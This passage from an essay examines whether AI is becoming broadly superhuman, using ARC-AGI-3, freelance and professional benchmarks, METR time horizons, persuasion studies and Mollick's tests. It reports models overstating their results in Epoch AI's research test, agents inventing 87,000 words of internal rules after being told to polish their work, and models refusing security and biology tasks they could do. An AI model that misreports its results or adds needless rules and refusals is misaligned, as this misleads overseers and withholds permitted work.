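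Harnesses such as Schema contribute more, because people have decided in advance how the model should investigate a game. Schema raised Sol's score on the public set to 95.35 percent, although Sol got a second run at higher effort on games where it first scored below 80. So Sol could write and test the necessary programs, but it seldom organised its work this way without the harness. Within a few weeks, Astra apparently did something similar without a special harness.

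Results on public games need caution. *Memento 3* (2026) notes that several designs score close to perfect on them when they use strong models, so finishing the public set cannot show how much a particular design contributed. High scores can also come from stored answers rather than skill. In Bedi (2026), *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 percent after reading manuals that a GPT-5.6 agent had written. This shows how well a weaker model can use good notes, but the games were effectively no longer unfamiliar to it.

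### Has training made the games familiar?

Developers may also have trained their models on thousands of games like these. The games would suit such training well because a model can write new ones as programs, and a computer can check at once whether an agent has won. Outsiders usually can't find out whether developers have done this.

Some evidence supports this. Models had been improving quickly on ARC-AGI-2, but they scored below 1 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. If they had a general ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the change of format should have hurt them less, although the standard harness was partly to blame for the low scores. Astra's 96.7 percent at the lowest reasoning effort is also consistent with practice, since training on the results of search reduces the need to search. One of the entries Frieder selected also used weights trained by reinforcement learning,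 though not on the test games.

Practice cannot fully explain Sol's score, however, because OpenAI nearly tripled it without further training. The semi-private games are also hidden, and the designers made them different from one another, so a trained model would still have to discover the rules of each. Outside the benchmark, OpenAI cites Sol's win in a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a video game released after Sol's training data ended. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the game is a sequel and people had written a great deal about the original.

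A model that has practised exploring new games may have learned a method that works on games it has never seen. People also bring years of experience with games and gadgets to the same test. The broad outcome depends on how widely the model's method applies. Developers will need to provide separate practice for each kind of unfamiliar problem if the method works only on small grids with a few keys, but not if it also helps an engineer's assistant diagnose an unfamiliar machine.

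### New rules with quick answers

The games are unfamiliar, but an agent can easily check its theories about them. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, which the game shows immediately, so the agent can compare every theory with its records. It also knows for certain when it has won a level.

Like the results with obscure programming languages, Astra's score is therefore evidence against the idea that AI needs plentiful data about each problem, but it is weak evidence about problems whose solutions are hard to check. The score also compares AI with ordinary people playing an unfamiliar game, whereas broadly superhuman AI would have to outperform experts in their own professions.

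Marcus has argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit representations of objects and the rules that govern them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on the day of the release, Marcus (2026) saw Astra's notes as a vindication of this view. But Marcus called the robustness of this ability "THE key question" and expected Astra to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended work. These expectations are close to the predictions of the narrow outcome.

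Chollet's recent position has to be inferred from joint work. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe the main development of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a solution to one task. In its April 2026 report, which names Chollet as the benchmark's designer, the foundation argues that reasoning models can automate any field in which they have enough knowledge and exact feedback. It describes human reasoning, by contrast, as not bound by knowledge of the field.

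Chollet was also an early reviewer of ARC Prize's more generous September post on Astra. In it, the foundation calls Astra's results "meaningful progress towards generalization" and accepts that Astra can work out cause and effect in a new environment and reach goals without instructions. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. In Faisal's account of the December results, the organisers add that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once somebody has formalised them.

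The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027 and will require models to produce new ideas as well as discover existing rules. Its first scores should be especially informative if they come from models that finished training before anyone outside the foundation had seen the format, and if the harness lets those models remember their reasoning. A high score under those conditions would be hard to attribute to practice. A score near zero, followed by a rapid rise within a few months, would suggest that models still have to learn each kind of unfamiliar problem separately.

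## Comparisons with human professionals and on simple tasks

The most direct way to test whether AI is broadly superhuman is to give it the work that professionals do and compare its results with theirs in each field. The conclusion depends on both the tasks and the comparison group.

### Choosing a human baseline

A human baseline is a record of how people did on the same tasks as the AI. In an invented example, five engineers try to fix a software bug. Three fix it, in two, three and four hours, and the other two give up after eight hours each. The successful engineers took three hours on average, but the group spent 25 hours on three fixes, or more than eight hours per fix. An AI system that always fixes the bug in five hours is slower than the average successful engineer but needs less time per fix than the group.

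Human baselines also become expensive as tasks get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Researchers can save money by using work that somebody has already done for a client.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, did this with 240 projects, most of which they bought from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

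An AI agent gets the original brief and files. Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether it fulfils the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers had first tried detailed lists of criteria, but a design could meet every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, mostly cheap ones that made up only 1.2 percent of the total price. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, more than sixteen times the best score 13 months earlier, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

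A typical freelancer would score far below 100 percent. If two equally good freelancers did the same projects and evaluators rated their work equal on a fifth of them, each would do at least as well as the other on 60 percent. By that standard, Fable 5.2 is still slightly behind the freelancers. The freelancers may have sold the researchers their better work, in which case an average professional would also score below 60 percent.

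The 2025 agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive charts. They often failed at architecture, game development and web development, where they had to look at the result or try it out to find mistakes. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 percent of the agents' work, missing parts in 36 percent and corrupted files in 18 percent.

Ease of checking alone does not explain this pattern, since a program can easily detect a corrupted file but no program can tell whether a logo is good. Plentiful data explains the logos better, because image generators learn from enormous numbers of pictures.

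The index leaves out projects that involve talking to clients, working in a team or waiting a long time for results, such as improving a website's position in search results. A system could therefore get a perfect score and still be worse than people at much of what freelancers do.

### Professional tasks with automatic scoring

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped collect the tasks, which are based on projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. Programs score most of the results against the expert's own files, which the agent cannot see. In a manufacturing task, for example, the program might first check that the cutting tool never collides with anything, then measure the accuracy of the part.

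The table gives the percentage of public tasks on which three of the strongest agents got full credit in the June 2026 paper.

| Agent and model | Easiest group | One or more tasks from every field | Hardest group | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 22.0 |

The 2.6 percent in the hardest group is one task out of 38. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82 percent on Terminal-Bench, a set of shorter tasks that an agent can do by typing commands.

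These results show that the agents were far from a professional standard, but the paper gives no pass rate for people. A second expert might also fail some of the checks, especially within the five hours each agent had.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had similar strengths, although they come from different companies. With partial credit, both averaged roughly 55 to 85 percent in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, 50 to 55 percent in business and law, and less than 25 percent in education. Sun, Han and colleagues suggest that one reason for this pattern is that models practise using tools mostly on tasks close to programming.

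They also examined the failures of an agent that used Claude Opus 4.7. In about three quarters of them, it had misunderstood the task or chosen the wrong approach. The researchers attribute this mainly to a lack of specialised knowledge, and note that agents often improvised scripts instead of using the software professionals use. This supports the view that AI needs data from each field, since the agent had more trouble knowing which steps a professional would take than carrying them out.

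A different choice of tasks can reverse the ranking of fields. In *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, the best model scored 12 percent overall, and nearly every model scored zero in law and finance. Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that challenge the strongest models, and their law and finance tasks turned out to be especially hard. These zeros therefore do not show that models are worse at law than at chip design, or worse than lawyers. Safety restrictions also lowered some models' scores in biology and computer security, where models may refuse tasks they could do.

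### How long a task can be

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI against the time that skilled people need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's standard method fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1. The model would then have a 50 percent chance of completing a 27-hour task and an 80 percent chance of completing one of just under seven hours, but it would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 16 minutes or less. A model with a long time horizon can therefore still fail fairly often on short tasks.

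*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people tested.

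The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. METR's usual method averages the times of the people who succeeded and ignores those who failed, as in the first calculation for the five engineers. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting the failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If all the human times were too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. That estimate could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

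Doubling an AI's time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

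Time horizons could show how far one field lags behind another. If both grow at METR's rate and one is longer by a factor of *r*, then

lag in months = 3.6 × log₂(*r*)

A field whose time horizon is a tenth as long would be about a year behind, which many people would still call roughly the same time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's results with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The estimated time horizons for an 80 percent chance of success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios correspond to lags of about 18 and 19 months under the formula.

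However, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, as we would expect if AI becomes superhuman only in narrow tasks. The comparison is rough, because the estimates extrapolate from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and because the companies and METR measured different tasks.

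Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason to expect AI to improve at different rates on different tasks. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Work that depends on judgment

METR's November tests also included tasks without automatic scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The same models can do days of software work, so these failures support the narrow outcome. However, METR's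 staff probably have high standards for work in their own speciality, and METR also found improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

AI has done much better at persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both are strong comparison groups, and no program can check whether an argument will persuade someone.

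This is evidence against the idea that AI can be superhuman only where answers can be checked exactly. It is weaker evidence against the narrow outcome as a whole, because people have written a lot of persuasive text and persuasion has quick feedback. Even without a formal checker, researchers can find out within minutes whether someone has changed their mind or made a donation.

Two tests from October 2026 gave apparently opposite results on AI research. In Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Opus used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

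In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI instead asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2 percent. Both models also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

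Experiments can measure progress in both tests, so a missing checker does not explain this difference. The tests used different models and also compared them with people in different ways. Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus with experts who attempted the same tasks, whereas Epoch AI compared its models with a method that people know about because it worked.

If 100 research teams each have a 1 percent chance of inventing such a method, at least one will probably succeed, but a model as good as a typical team would fail 99 times out of 100. Epoch AI's result shows that the models could not match one of the field's successes, but they may still have been as good as an average researcher. AI could be broadly superhuman without every system making such discoveries on demand, though it would be hard to call AI superhuman at research if it never made them.

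### One professor's tests in several fields

Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do on a computer. Mollick judged that Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" qualifies. Being broadly superhuman requires slightly more, since AI must surpass those experts.

In one test, Fable had to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year and need only 20 minutes of Mollick's time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water projects are about to receive funding. It read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had handed in the plan, but he stopped the test before Fable could run the business. The result shows that Fable can write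 a good plan, but the quality of a plan is easier to judge than whether a business will succeed.

In another test, Fable turned a famously difficult literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into a website. Mollick thought the work would have taken people months, and found no major errors in it. The first version was accurate but dull, and the second was a childish game about ringing bells. Mollick had to point out each problem, which Fable then fixed within minutes. He was unsure whether to blame the model's taste or the instructions.

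Fable also had trouble judging how much work was enough. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news report on Mollick's tests, describes how a team of AI agents built 328 virtual worlds in two days. Mollick told them to stop building new ones and polish what they had. Within days, they had created an internal bureaucracy with 87,000 words of rules.

These are Mollick's impressions alone, and he compared the business plan with students' work rather than successful entrepreneurs' work. They are still useful because an expert examined the work closely, and a benchmark score would not have shown that the literature course was dull.

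### Easy questions

The opposite approach is to test models on questions that most people can answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in groups of four similar ones. In one question, models have to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, they have to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

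The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to answer consistently across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, their average fell to 85.8 percent. They had no trouble finding the right answer at least once in any group, so the problem was reliability. If an agent had a 97 percent chance of success on each step and its errors were independent, it would complete a 50-step job without a mistake only 22 percent of the time.

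Models fail at easy tasks less often than these questions suggest, because Kelly and colleagues started each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four attempts, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. A person who had to answer every variant correctly several times would also make some mistakes.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, because reasoning doesn't correct a misread picture. Haznitrama and colleagues also found that GPT-5 did much better on a memory game when it had a written description of the pictures. More search therefore seems to do little to make up for poor perception.

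An older test that covers more abilities shows the same weakness. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues compared models with a well-educated adult in ten areas of mental ability, each worth ten points. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but only four points in visual processing and none for storing new information over the long term. Mazeika and colleagues link many of the failures on freelance projects to weaknesses like these.

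The profile caps scores at ten in each area, so it cannot show that a model is superhuman in any of them. Its score of zero for long-term storage is also partly out of date for whole systems, since agents now keep notes in files.

### Are the gaps closing or moving?

On a fixed set of tasks, the gap between AI and people can close quickly, as it has on the freelance projects. But testers keep replacing solved tasks with harder ones, so new failures would keep appearing even if AI were steadily approaching experts in every field. Mollick's examples suggest that AI's most noticeable weaknesses have shifted from simple errors and invented facts to taste and judgment. To measure progress fairly, researchers would need to choose tasks in many fields now, record how experts do on them, and test new models on the same tasks for several years.

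The gaps also have more than one cause. Models miscount mugs even though the task has a clear right answer and people can label pictures cheaply, so scarce data and the lack of a checker don't easily explain the errors. A more likely cause is how models process images, and better vision might remove such errors in many fields at once, from architecture to web design.

Length alone does not seem to stop current models from finishing a task when they can test their work as they go. According to 凤凰网, an engineer at Anthropic had Fable 5.2 lead more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system that starts up on a laptop. Anthropic reports that the model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In both cases, agents could find errors by running the code or the proof checker.

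How well AI does a task seems to depend more on feedback than on whether the task has an exact answer. AI does well at persuasion, where people react at once, and worse at designing useful tests of AI, where only a few specialists can judge the result. On long tasks with little feedback, an early mistake in judgment can spoil weeks of work before anyone notices it.

Much senior professional work is of this kind, including managing a company and choosing what to research. People also get little feedback on such work, and experience may not make them good at it, as with the judges and parole officers on Shanteau's list. AI might therefore surpass experts in some of these fields without becoming very good at them, but it would be hard to show that it had.
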